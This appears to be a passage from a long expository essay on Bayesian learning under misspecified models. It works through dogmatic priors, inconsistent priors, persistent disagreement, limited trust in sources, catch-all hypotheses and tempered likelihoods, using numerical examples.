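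Savage had a further reason not to expect one prior to cover everything. He thought it ridiculous, as practical advice, to tell people to choose a single plan for life after considering every possible state of the world, although a rational person would do so in principle. Nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He thought people should instead apply the theory to *small worlds*, simplified descriptions in which each state stands for many detailed ones. The learner's "state A" covers A with a working detector, a broken detector, or a detector connected backwards.

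This simplification does no harm if the probabilities in the small world match those the person would reach by working through the detailed one. The learner's probabilities probably would not match, because anyone who considered the detailed states would give some probability to the detector being broken, and would then treat a long run of readings as evidence about the detector as well as about the state. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a small world that looks coherent but has the wrong probabilities. But he admitted that he had no practical test for recognising one, so he gives the dogmatic learner no help in finding the mistake.

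The appeal to small worlds therefore supports the learner's calculations but not its choice of problem, and it does not settle when the learner should move to a larger world. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes a partial answer from the philosopher Abner Shimony, whose learner reasons about a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and adds new ones as people propose them.

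Suppose that, after 1,000 typical readings, an engineer inspects the detector and reports that it shows *a* 55% of the time in either state. Shimony's learner would have to take this claim seriously. If it gives the claim the probability it would have deserved at the start, say 1%, the 1,000 readings raise that probability to about 78%. After only 100 readings, it would have been about 3%. Until someone proposes such a hypothesis, Shimony's learner behaves exactly like the dogmatic one. It depends on other people to look for faults, much as Gelman and Shalizi's scientist has to check the model from outside.

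### Wide priors that learn the wrong thing

Removing the zeros from a prior does not always protect a learner. Freedman showed in 1963 that when there are infinitely many kinds of signal, a learner can grow confident in a wrong answer even if it spreads its prior widely enough to leave no zeros.

Freedman constructed a prior for a die whose faces are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The true die shows 1 a quarter of the time, and each further face is three quarters as probable as the one before. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true die, yet a learner who starts from it becomes certain of a different die, which shows 1 three quarters of the time and makes each further face a quarter as probable as the one before.

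A simplified construction shows how this can happen:

1. Give the wrong die half of the prior probability.
2. Divide the other half among truncated copies of the true die. Copy k has nearly the same probabilities as the true die up to face k, but never shows a higher face.
3. Make the prior probability of copy k proportional to exp(−2^k), which shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

Some copies are arbitrarily close to the true die, so every neighbourhood of the true die has positive prior probability. But the first roll above k rules out copy k. After 1,000 rolls of the true die, the highest face rolled is typically about 25, and only copies that go at least that high survive. The rolls are about e^2,200 times more probable under a surviving copy than under the wrong die, but that copy's prior probability was more than e^33,000,000 times smaller. Further rolls eliminate more copies, and the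 prior probability of the survivors falls much faster than the evidence for them can grow, so the learner becomes certain of the wrong die.

We could add similar short-lived hypotheses near every other possible die, with equally tiny probabilities. The prior would then have full support, and the learner would still go wrong. Every hypothesis near the truth gives probability zero to some face that will eventually appear, so its KL divergence from the true die is infinite, while the wrong die's is only about 2.2. Full support guarantees hypotheses whose face probabilities are close to the true ones, but the learner needs hypotheses with a small KL divergence from the true die.

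Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would ever use a prior like that, according to Diaconis and Freedman, who answered with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed. The task is to estimate a quantity from measurements with random errors, whose distribution is unknown except that it is symmetric around zero. The prior for the quantity is a bell curve. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to spread probability over all possible distributions. Here it is centred on the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes very large errors much more common.

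This prior looks extremely open-minded. But when no two measurements are identical, the posterior can behave almost as if the learner were certain that the errors follow the Cauchy distribution. It then settles on whatever value θ gives the smallest average of

log[1 + (X − θ)²]

where X is a measurement. Suppose that the true value is zero and that nearly all the errors are close to −2 or +2, with a small, narrow peak at zero. At θ = 0 the average is about log 5, or 1.61. At θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73 it is about log 4, or 1.39. With a large sample, the learner's estimate is therefore near 1.73 about half the time and near −1.73 the other half. The simple average of the measurements would have found the right answer. The learner has ended up where a dogmatic one with a Cauchy signal model would, including the tie between two equally good fits.

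Such failures are common by one mathematical standard. Belot reports that, for the infinite die, typical priors have full support and yet fail for typical true dice. "Typical" has a technical meaning here that comes from topology, which studies closeness without measuring distances or probabilities.

Freedman found priors that are consistent for every infinite die, and Diaconis and Freedman illustrate them with a stick of length one. The length of a random piece broken off the stick is the probability of face 1, the length of a random piece broken off the remainder is the probability of face 2, and so on. A person with definite opinions about the first hundred faces can build those into the prior and use the stick for the rest. Every prior has a consistent prior of this kind close to it, so a small change to the prior can be enough to fix the problem. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that people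 should not use very flexible priors mechanically, because in problems with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data".

None of this affects the learner with the broken detector if it only needs to estimate how often the detector shows *a*. The detector has only two possible readings, so a prior with full support is enough. But if the detector reported numbers with errors from an unknown distribution, replacing a narrow prior with a wide one might not help. The learner would then need to test the wide prior on simulated data before relying on it.

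### Must a Bayesian expect to succeed?

Belot's "Bayesian Orgulity" (orgulity is an old word for pride) argues that the convergence theorems force a kind of arrogance on Bayesian learners. This is a different complaint, and it would apply even to a learner with an excellent prior.

Suppose a learner watches an endless stream of readings from a detector and wants to know whether the detector will ever jam, meaning that from some point on it shows the same letter forever. No finite number of readings can settle this, because a detector that has shown a thousand *a* signals in a row may show a *b* next, and one that has worked for years may jam tomorrow. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the learner has seen, some further readings would raise its probability of a jam to at least one half and others would lower it below one half.

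An adversary can keep any such learner from ever settling by showing it readings that make a jam seem likely, then readings that make a jam seem unlikely, and repeating this forever. Belot proves that such streams are typical in the topological sense, which we can understand through a game. Two players take turns adding as many readings as they like to the stream. Whatever the first player adds, the second can keep the learner from settling by adding, on each turn, readings that take its probability of a jam above one half and then below it.

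If a learner's prior satisfies the standard axioms of probability, a convergence theorem closely related to Doob's implies that the learner gives probability zero to the set of streams on which it fails. Belot objects that Bayesians are not allowed to admit any chance of failure, although they can see how many streams they would fail on. Belot does not blame them for the failure itself, since every open-minded method fails on typical streams.

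### Does topology matter?

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that topology is a bad guide to what people should believe, though they did not dispute Belot's mathematics. They read Belot as forbidding anyone to be certain of a topologically small set of streams. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, illustrate how implausible that ban would be. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair expects the share of heads to settle at one half, but the streams in which it does so form a topologically small set. A stricter ban, which gives every small set probability zero, would force people to be certain that the share of heads will swing forever between values near zero and near one. Cisewski and colleagues prefer to explain modesty as a willingness to let new facts resolve disputes between rivals.

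Nielsen and Stewart answer that this objection applies to a stronger claim than Belot needs. Belot can accept that people may be certain of success and object only to Bayesianism requiring them to be. Their reading fits Belot's text better, since Belot complains that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty. But they also sympathise with the view that topology is irrelevant. They say a truly convincing version of Belot's argument would have to explain when and why confidence should follow topological size, which nobody has yet done.

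### Changing the axioms

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) accepts that it can be rational to doubt one's own eventual success, and gives up the standard axiom of *countable additivity* to allow it. This axiom requires that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

De Finetti had already objected to the axiom of countable additivity with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. Some ticket must win, so the axiom requires the tickets' probabilities to sum to one. But equal probabilities sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise, so no one who accepts the axiom can consider the lottery fair. Someone who requires additivity only for finitely many outcomes can give each ticket probability zero and still be certain that one will win.

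The convergence theorem also depends on countable additivity, so a learner who drops that axiom can doubt that they will reach the truth. This answers Belot only for Bayesians willing to drop the axiom, and Elga concedes that the others are stuck with their confidence. Nielsen and Stewart extend the result by constructing, for any ordinary prior, another that assigns the same probability to every finite run of readings but gives positive probability to every topologically typical set of failures. They concede that Belot's argument, if its assumptions are sound, adds to the case against requiring countable additivity.

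This modesty may have no practical effect. In *Deceptive Credences* (2020), Gong, Kadane and colleagues call a stream deceptive if it leads the learner to certainty in a falsehood. The learner cannot tell this certainty from the justified kind. If one learner initially gives a 10% chance to being deceived about some question and another gives it no chance, but every stream leads both to certainty, right or wrong, they will eventually make the same decisions. Gong and colleagues show that some of Nielsen and Stewart's modest priors have this defect for some hypotheses. In Elga's example, the learner is sure from the start that it will be deceived.

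Their simplest result describes the dogmatic learner exactly. The learner stays certain that the share of *a* will settle at either 40% or 60%, whatever the readings. If it settles at 55%, this certainty was false all along, and dropping countable additivity would not change that.

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, 2022) keeps the standard axioms and refines the idea of an endless stream of data. An earlier reply by Huttegger treated hypotheses as equivalent if only an infinite amount of data could separate them. The 2022 paper instead models the stream in more detail, using infinitesimals and "unlimited" numbers, which are larger than any ordinary number. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin an unlimited number of times, the learner's probability that the last toss lands heads is still one half after any ordinary number of tosses. The learner therefore does not expect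 to approach the truth about the last toss, although it can expect to find the long-run share of heads.

In this framework, learners expect to succeed only where they think limited evidence is enough. Huttegger grants that applying the original theorem to some infinite hypotheses is troubling, even without Belot's topology. The theorem remains true. A drawback of the framework is that two learners may disagree about which questions limited evidence can answer, because that judgement depends on their priors.

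These repairs would change nothing for the learner that is sure of A, because its odds after 170 or 10,000 readings come from finite runs, on which the modified priors can agree with the ordinary one. The learner could also have been modest about whether it would learn the state without changing any axiom. The theorems cover only identifiable parameters and, as Belot points out, someone who sees only the results of tosses does not expect to learn whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Similarly, a learner that gave a 1% chance that the detector ignores the state would have given about a 1% chance to never finding out whether the state is A or B.

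## Widen the model: leave room for other ways the signals could arise

In the Cromwell's rule example, a learner that allowed for a broken detector eventually changed its mind about state A. Its belief over a whole run shows how this repair works and what the learner can never find out from the readings.

### One per cent for a broken detector

As before, the true state is B, and the detector shows *a* on 55% of readings regardless of the state. The learner now starts with three hypotheses: "working, in state A" at 49.5%, "working, in state B" at 49.5%, and "broken" at 1%. "Broken" again means that *a* has the same frequency in either state, and the learner initially treats every frequency as equally probable.

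To find how well "broken" predicts a sequence with r *a* signals in n readings, the learner averages the sequence's probability over all frequencies x from zero to one:

P(data | broken) = ∫ x^r (1 − x)^(n − r) dx = r! (n − r)! / (n + 1)!

The open-minded gambler's forecasts gave the sequence this same probability, so the gambler's wealth is also the factor by which the readings favour "broken" over "working, in state A". A broken detector's readings carry no information about the state, so the learner's belief in A is the probability of "working, in state A" plus half the probability of "broken".

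| Readings | Probability of "broken" | Belief in A | Forecast that the next reading is *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 98% | 59.6% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 94% | 59.4% |
| 1,420 | 50% | 75% | 57.5% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 53% | 55.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 55.0% |

For the first 200 readings, this learner behaves almost exactly like the dogmatic one. The readings soon eliminate state B. "Broken" also becomes less probable, because it spread its probability over all frequencies, including 10% and 90%, which the readings quickly rule out. "Working, in state A" put all its probability on 60%, which is close to the true frequency.

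After that, state A's small misfit begins to count. For a typical run, the odds of "broken" against "working, in state A" are about

(1/49.5) × (1.25/√n) × e^(0.0051n)

The first factor is the prior odds. The second penalises "broken" for spreading its probability over all frequencies, and it falls slowly. The last grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the KL divergence of state A's predictions from the detector's true behaviour. The probability of "broken" returns to 1% after about 400 readings, and "broken" becomes the most probable explanation after about 1,420. From then on the learner increasingly treats the readings as irrelevant to the state, so its belief in A returns to the 50% it started with.

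After 1,000 typical readings from a working detector in state A, the learner is still 99.96% sure of A.

The extra hypothesis also lets the learner react sensibly to too many *a* signals. After 60 *a* signals in 100 readings, it is 99.8% sure of A. Getting 90 in 100 made the dogmatic learner far more confident in A. With the extra hypothesis, the learner is instead practically certain that the detector is broken, and its belief in A is 50%.

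### Trusting a source less than completely

The same idea applies to a single message. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who receives a signal along with a description of how the source produces signals. The person trusts the description with probability τ and otherwise relies on an alternative account. The probability of a signal in each state is then

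τ × P(signal | state, description) + (1 − τ) × P(signal | state, alternative)

In their example, someone gets a text message asking for money. A family member would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is two to one in both cases, so a completely trusting recipient who started at 50% would end up 67% confident that the sender was in need, whichever of the two sent it.

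Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the message is from a scammer, who would always ask for money. The belief that the sender is in need becomes 66% for the family member but only 50.2% for the acquaintance. A real acquaintance was so unlikely to ask for money that a scam explains the request far better, and the reader's confidence that the message is genuine falls from 99% to about 1.5%.

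Noor and Yang argue that this distinguishes limited trust from complete trust. Under complete trust, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so making a signal rarer by the same factor in every state does not change the resulting beliefs. They prove that if people violate this condition but satisfy the other standard conditions for Bayesian updating, their beliefs follow the mixture above. Such people can seem to break Bayes's rule while applying it to a wider model. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the description they were given.

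If the alternative account is uninformative, the person's belief always moves less than the description alone would justify. Limited trust can also reinforce existing opinions. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, but someone who is 80% sure of A thinks there is a 50% chance that its signal is a coin toss. If A is true as often as this person thinks, their belief in A after one signal averages 83%, while the belief of a Bayesian who fully trusted the source would average 80%. A signal for B makes the coin toss seem more likely, so the person discounts it more than a signal for A.

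It matters a great deal whether the learner doubts the source or each signal separately, because it can discover a fault only if it considers one that persists from reading to reading. Noor and Yang's analysis of two signals treats each as a fresh draw from the mixture. Suppose our learner did the same, and thought that each reading had its own 1% chance of being a coin toss. It would then be certain that *a* appears on 59.9% of readings in state A and 40.1% in state B. This model is also dogmatic, and after 2,000 typical readings from the broken detector, the learner's odds for A would be 7 × 10^34 to one.

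### The readings reveal the frequency but not the state

The learner's belief in A returned to 50% because of the particular fault it allowed for. Suppose it had instead reserved the 1% for a weak detector, which shows *a* with some unknown frequency above one half in state A, and *b* with that same frequency in state B. The learner would then have become certain of A after seeing the 55% detector's signals.

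If it had split the 1% equally between the two faults, its belief in A would settle at 75%. A broken detector is as likely to show *a* 55% of the time in state A as in state B. A weak detector can do so only in state A, where it is twice as likely as a broken one to have a frequency near 55%, because its possible frequencies cover half the range. The odds are therefore three to one in favor of A. All three learners end up with the same correct forecast of 55%, but their beliefs about the state will still differ however many more readings they get.

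Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their full-support model, a person has a probability density over the frequency of *a* in each state, f_A and f_B, and neither density is zero anywhere. If the long-run frequency turns out to be ρ, the person's belief in A converges to

P(A) f_A(ρ) / [P(A) f_A(ρ) + P(B) f_B(ρ)]

where P(A) and P(B) are the prior probabilities of the states. After many signals, only frequencies very close to ρ still explain the data. What remains to be compared is how probable the person thought such frequencies were in state A and in state B before seeing any data. Unlike the dogmatic learner, this person does not attribute a surprising frequency to chance, and their forecasts approach ρ whatever it is.

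In return, the person gives up certainty about the state. Both densities are positive at every frequency, so the probability they assign to a state never converges to exactly zero or one. People with different priors will end up agreeing about future signals but, except by coincidence, not about the state. The state may still be the question they care about, as it was in the dispute over Iraq's weapons.

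### Two people who expect to disagree

Acemoglu and colleagues show with an example that people who have only a little doubt about the signals can still end up disagreeing more than a little. We can add numbers to their example.

A sceptic initially gives state A a probability of one third, and a believer gives it two thirds. The sceptic is 99% sure that 60% of a source's signals, give or take half a percentage point, are *a* in state A and *b* in state B. The believer is 99% sure that the figure is 62%, with the same margin. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are unrelated to the state and could have any frequency.

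Each person's density is 99.01 inside the narrow band they expect and 0.01 everywhere else. A frequency inside the band for state A therefore multiplies the odds of A by 9,901, and a frequency outside both bands leaves the odds unchanged.

| Long-run share of *a* | Sceptic's final belief in A | Believer's final belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 55% | 33% | 67% |
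| 40% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 38% | 33% | under 0.1% |

Whatever signals the source sends, their final beliefs differ by at least a third. Both can predict this disagreement before they see any signals. The sceptic is 99% sure that the frequency will be near 60% or 40%, which would reveal the state to him, and he knows that the believer will dismiss the same signals as uninformative. The believer expects to learn the state from signals that the sceptic will dismiss.

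Making the doubts smaller does not help. If the 1%, the width of the bands and the distance between 60% and 62% all shrink towards zero together, and the bands still don't overlap, each person becomes practically certain that they will learn the state and that the other will not.

The fragility theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues extends this to every standard model in which each person is certain of one frequency for each state. Arbitrarily close to any such model, there are full-support beliefs under which both people are almost sure that a substantial disagreement will remain, even if the model gives them the same frequencies. Not every small doubt has this effect, since two people with exactly the same doubts and the same prior would always agree. As each person's doubts shrink, their confidence that they will find the true state always approaches certainty, but agreement also requires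 confidence that the other person will find it.

In the example, belief in A oddly jumps up and back down as the share of *a* rises. Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can persist even if a higher share of *a* never lowers anyone's belief in A, though people are then no longer almost certain to disagree.

The disagreement can change how people act before any signals arrive. Suppose the sceptic owns an asset that pays $1 in state A and nothing in state B. The believer can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer now and another after a long run of signals. In the standard model, they trade at once for 33 cents, and the believer expects a profit of 33 cents. With the small doubts above, the believer does better to wait. The believer sees a two-thirds chance that the signals will prove the state is A while the sceptic learns nothing and still accepts 33 cents. The expected profit from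 waiting is about two thirds of 67 cents, or 44 cents.

### Agreement in the meantime

The beliefs in the last table are limits, which can take a long time to reach. Suppose the source shows *a* on exactly 60% of signals.

| Signals | Sceptic's belief in A | Believer's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 53% | 84% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |
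| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |

For thousands of signals, the believer can't tell a frequency of 60% from the expected 62%, so both people read the signals as coming from a working source in state A. Once there are enough signals to tell the two frequencies apart, the believer decides that the source is uninformative and goes back to the prior.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a middle period exists whenever people would agree in the standard model. If the doubts are small enough, the period can be as long and the agreement as close as one likes. But in their example, where the chance of an uninformative source and the width of the bands are both one in a thousand, expected disagreement starts growing rapidly after only about 30 signals.

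This limits what the fragility theorem implies for economists who assume that everyone shares the same beliefs. That assumption may be a good approximation if people have seen a moderate amount of evidence. But the theorem refutes the usual defence of it, which is that people with unlimited evidence must agree.

### Thin and thick tails

Narrow bands with sharp edges are a special case. A person's density would usually fall off gradually on either side of the frequency they expect, and whether people agree then depends on how fast it falls in its *tails*, far from that frequency.

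Suppose the sceptic expects 60% of signals to be *a* in state A and 60% to be *b* in state B, while the believer expects 70% in each case. If 60% of the signals turn out to be *a*, the sceptic concludes that the state is A. That share is 10 points from the 70% the believer expects in state A and 30 points from the 30% the believer expects in state B. The believer's conclusion depends on how much less probable a 30-point gap is than a 10-point one.

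With a bell curve, which has thin tails, the answer changes as doubt shrinks. The larger surprise is 55 times less probable than the smaller one if the standard deviation is 10 points, and almost nine million times less probable if it is 5. As their doubts shrink to zero, both people become certain of A.

With thick tails, the density might fall with the square of the distance. A surprise three times as large is then one-ninth as probable, however narrow the curve. If the believer started out thinking the states equally likely, their belief in A stops at 90%, while the sceptic's reaches almost 100%. The gap would disappear if the two people expected the same frequency.

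Acemoglu and colleagues explain that thick tails often come from uncertainty about how wide a distribution is. For example, someone who assumes a bell curve but doesn't know its width ends up with a distribution whose tails are thicker than a bell curve's.

Thin tails can bring back the dogmatic learner's overconfidence, so agreement is not always a point in their favour. Suppose the believer uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, and the frequency turns out to be 51%. That is 9.5 standard deviations below the frequency expected in state A and 10.5 above the one expected in state B. Both deviations are extremely improbable, yet the believer's odds for A end up at 22,000 to one. With the thick-tailed density, they would be about 1.2 to one. The thin-tailed believer has full support and correct forecasts, but still reads far too much into a frequency that fits neither state.

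### Measurements that contradict each other

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* finds the same dependence on tails in a problem where the unknown can take any value. It assumes enough data to eliminate chance errors, leaving only faults in the model. Suppose three laboratories measure the same length and, after endless repetition, get 8, 10 and 12 centimetres. A model that assumes every laboratory is accurate can't be right. The best-fitting value, with the smallest sum of squared errors, is 10.

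Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering all lengths equally likely and believes that each laboratory has its own fault, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The posterior is centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 0.06, just as narrow as if the laboratories had agreed perfectly. As the assumed size of the faults shrinks to zero, the belief concentrates entirely on 10, even though two of the measurements show that the faults are large.

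The paper shows that this happens in general for thin-tailed priors that depend only on the overall size of the faults. Someone with such a prior who learns that the faults are at least a certain size thinks they are hardly any larger than that. That person therefore concludes that the true length must be close to the best-fitting value, which requires the smallest faults.

A slight change to the prior undoes this. Suppose the Bayesian gives a 1% chance to larger faults, with a standard deviation of 2. Larger faults fit the measurements so much better that almost all the probability moves to them, and the posterior's standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 1.15. The paper proves that any fixed alternative covering every size and pattern of fault will gain almost all the probability, however little it starts with, if the originally assumed faults are small enough and the measurements conflict.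 A prior with thick tails also prevents the belief from concentrating, and the remaining uncertainty grows with the conflict between the measurements. Acting on the best-fitting value as if it were true is therefore reasonable only for someone with a rather special prior.

The paper offers an interval as an alternative. With k measurements of one quantity that deserve equal weight, it is

average ± t × √[J / (k − 1)] / √k

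where J is the sum of squared deviations from the average. The number t comes from a standard statistical table, and is 4.3 for three measurements and 95% coverage. Measurements of 9, 10 and 11 give an interval from 7.5 to 12.5, while 8, 10 and 12 give one from 5 to 15.

A common alternative, which sets a limit on the size of the faults in advance, does the opposite. Suppose the squared faults can add up to at most 9. Measurements of 9, 10 and 11 then allow true lengths from 8.5 to 11.5, but the more contradictory 8, 10 and 12 allow only 9.4 to 10.6. The conflict between the laboratories accounts for most of the permitted total, leaving little room for an error they all share.

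The interval in the paper needs no such limit. Before seeing the data, people expect it to contain the truth 95% of the time if their prior is centred on zero fault and treats all combinations of faults of the same overall size as equally probable. This is a strong assumption because it rules out a special suspicion that all three laboratories copied the same faulty ruler. If they did, their measurements might agree perfectly, and the interval would then shrink to a single wrong value. The 95% is also an average across data sets, so someone who has seen the measurements may reasonably have more or less confidence in the interval.

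### Keeping track of what goes with what

A learner with a wider model must track more than one unknown, such as the state and the quality of the source. Loh and Phelan (2019) show in *Dimensionality and Disagreement* what can go wrong if the learner tracks them separately.

They give the example of a liberal and a conservative who watch the news under a conservative government. Reports that the country is getting weaker could mean that the country is weak and the media truthful, or that the country is strong and the media biased. The liberal takes the reports as evidence about the government, and the conservative takes them as evidence about the media. To use the reports properly, both would need to remember that the reports link the two questions, so that if the country is strong, the media are probably biased.

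In Loh and Phelan's model, two hidden processes each succeed or fail in every period. People see only the total number of successes, so when the total is one, they can't tell which process succeeded. Suppose each process has a success rate of either 80% (high) or 20% (low). Someone initially gives the first process a 60% chance of having the high rate and the second a 40% chance, then sees a total of one ten times in a row.

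A full Bayesian concludes that one process has the high rate and the other the low rate. The totals can't show which is which, so the odds that the first process has the high rate stay at their starting value of 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

Loh and Phelan's learner updates its belief about each process by Bayes's rule but doesn't store how the two beliefs are linked, so it treats them as independent before each new observation. After the first total of one, it is slightly more confident that the first process is the better one. It then uses that confidence to interpret the next total, and so repeatedly counts its own belief as evidence. After ten totals, it is 99.3% sure that the first process has the high rate.

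Someone who starts with the opposite opinion becomes equally sure of the opposite answer. Loh and Phelan prove that the two people will almost surely become completely certain of contradictory answers if one process has the high rate, the other has the low rate, and the possible rates are the same for both. If the possible rates differ slightly between the processes, a full Bayesian will find the right answer from the totals, but the learner that tracks its beliefs separately can still become certain of the wrong one. To correct itself, it would have to change both beliefs at once, because changing only one makes the totals harder to explain.

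The separate beliefs do not prevent anyone from learning the truth when both processes have the same rate, whether high or low, because totals of two or zero are then common enough.

Storing the links between unknowns can take a lot of memory. Twenty unknowns with two possible values each need only 20 probabilities if each unknown is stored separately, but over a million if every combination is recorded. People who widen a model to allow for many possible faults may therefore have to simplify the calculation, and these results show that the simplification can itself create false certainty.

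### Something else

All of these repairs require the learner to specify the alternatives. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and the statistician George Barnard objected to Savage that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Barnard's remarks, from a discussion printed in 1962, appear in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015).

Adding a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else", with whatever probability is left over runs into Gelman and Shalizi's objection to "none of the above", which is that nobody knows how probable it makes the data. That probability is an average over all the hypotheses the catch-all contains, and nobody can calculate it for hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

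It is also unsafe to estimate this average from the plausible alternatives alone. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines this shortcut, which can fail badly for the learner that reserved 1% for a broken detector. Suppose we want to know how well the denial of "working, in state A" predicts the first 1,000 typical readings. At the start, 98% of that denial's probability belongs to "working, in state B" and only 2% to "broken". Ignoring "broken" would still make our answer too small by a factor of more than 10^16, because state B predicts the readings so badly that nearly all of the average comes from "broken".

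Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, respond by representing the catch-all with a set of possible probability assignments instead of exact probabilities. When someone proposes a new theory, the learner takes it out of the catch-all and gives it its own probability, which leaves a smaller catch-all. The odds between the old hypotheses stay the same.

For the learner with the broken detector, the odds between "working, in state A" and "working, in state B" are 4 × 10^17 to one after 1,000 typical readings, whatever else might be true. The probability of state A has no definite value, because it depends on what the catch-all contains. Suppose an engineer suggests that the detector shows *a* 55% of the time in either state, and the learner decides that this hypothesis should have had a prior probability of 1%. The odds between the two old hypotheses do not change,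 but most of the probability moves to the engineer's hypothesis. Among the hypotheses now on the list, the learner's belief in A falls from near certainty to 61%.

This honestly describes what the learner knows, but it doesn't much help someone who must act before the engineer arrives. If the catch-all may contain anything, it could include a hypothesis that predicted the exact sequence of readings, and then the learner can't say anything useful about how probable state A is. To give a useful probability, the learner has to restrict what "something else" means.

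The hypothesis that a broken detector could have any frequency is a restriction of this kind. It makes definite predictions and covers every fault that changes only how often *a* appears, but not faults that affect the order of the readings. Acemoglu and colleagues note that even people whose beliefs have full support do not expect patterns over time to continue, because their model treats the order of the signals as irrelevant. If the detector began to alternate strictly between *a* and *b*, the learner with the wider model would correctly decide that the detector was broken and that *a* appears half the time, but would keep forecasting each reading at about 50%, however long the pattern lasted.

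## Slow the updating: make each observation count for less

To widen its model, a learner must specify other ways the signals could arise. If it can't think of any, it can still react less to each signal. Statisticians have proposed several rules for this, and economists have studied another that was first used to describe how people revise their opinions.

### Why the width of a posterior misleads

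When the unknown is a continuous quantity, the posterior usually becomes a narrow bell curve as data accumulate. People read its width as the likely size of their error. If the model is right, the width also matches how much the estimate would vary across new datasets, so 95% intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

According to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that the posterior is still a bell curve in large samples when the model is wrong. The curve is centred near the best-fitting parameter, but its width generally doesn't match the real variation of the estimate. The posterior's intervals therefore can't be relied on to cover the best-fitting value at their stated rate, a result for which the review cites Müller's 2013 work, among others.

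With one parameter and n observations, the two variances are

posterior variance = 1 / (nH)

variance of the estimate = J / (nH²)

H measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. J is the variance across observations of the log-likelihood's slope at that peak. The second formula is called the *sandwich variance* because, in its general form, J is between two copies of 1/H. If the model is right, J equals H and the two formulas give the same result.

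Suppose the learner at the bus stop, who assumes that waiting times follow a bell curve of known width, uses a standard deviation of 5 minutes when the real one is 10. The slope of the log-likelihood for a wait of x minutes is (x − average)/25, so H is 1/25 and J is 100/625. After 100 waits, the posterior for the average has a standard deviation of half a minute, but the estimate's standard deviation across repeated samples is one minute. The learner's 95% interval therefore contains the true average only about 67% of the time.

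For the learner with the broken detector, the problem is that the best-fitting parameter is the wrong state, A, rather than the width. The sandwich variance describes uncertainty about that best-fitting parameter. After 1,000 readings, fewer than one new run in a thousand would favour state B, so a statistician who corrected for sampling variation would still report, correctly, that A fits better than B.

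### Put a power on the likelihood

The simplest way to slow a learner down is to raise the likelihood to a power w, the *learning rate*:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

A rate of one gives Bayes's rule, and a rate of zero leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate of 0.1, an *a* from the detector multiplies the odds of A by 1.04 instead of 1.5. For the bus stop, a rate of 0.25 gives the posterior the correct width. But if the learner also studies a second stop, where the real standard deviation is 5 minutes as assumed, no single rate is right for both. A rate of 0.25 makes the second posterior twice as wide as it should be.

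Raising a probability to a power looks arbitrary. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give it a justification that doesn't require the model to be true. They treat the choice of a new belief as a decision, and look for the belief with the lowest total cost:

cost = w × (average loss on the data) + KL(new belief‖prior)

The loss measures how badly a parameter value fits the data, and the average weights each value by its probability under the new belief. The second term penalises moving far from the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the belief that minimises the total is the posterior with learning rate w.

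Suppose the learner starts at even odds, sees one *a* and uses a rate of one. Staying at 50% gives a total loss of 0.714, all of it from the data. Moving to certainty in A cuts the loss on the data to 0.511 but adds a penalty of 0.693, for a total of 1.204. The total is lowest, at 0.673 + 0.020 = 0.693, for a belief of 60%, which Bayes's rule also gives. With a rate of 0.1, the total is lowest for a belief of 51%.

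Bissiri and colleagues measure the distance from the prior by KL divergence because they require a learner to reach the same belief whether it processes two observations together or one after the other. They prove that KL divergence is the measure that satisfies this requirement.

The argument also allows other losses. For the earlier coin that lands heads 67% of the time, Bayes's rule favours the candidate of 40% over 90%. With squared error as the loss, 100 typical tosses instead favour 90% by about 7 to 1. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change which candidate fits better, but it raises the odds to about 500 million to 1. The scale of a loss is arbitrary, so someone has to set w.

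Bissiri and colleagues consider the learning rate for the log-likelihood already fixed at one. Their argument shows that a belief formed at a lower rate can be coherent, but it gives the dogmatic learner no reason to adopt a lower rate.

### Choose the rate

Most methods in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* choose a rate that gives the posterior a sensible width. Some adjust the rate until the posterior's intervals would cover the best-fitting value as often as they should in repeated samples. Another randomly reweights the data many times, records how much the estimate moves, and matches the posterior to that spread. Another matches the amount of information that an experiment should provide. These methods would all help at the bus stop, but they address sampling variation, which is not what misleads the learner with the detector.

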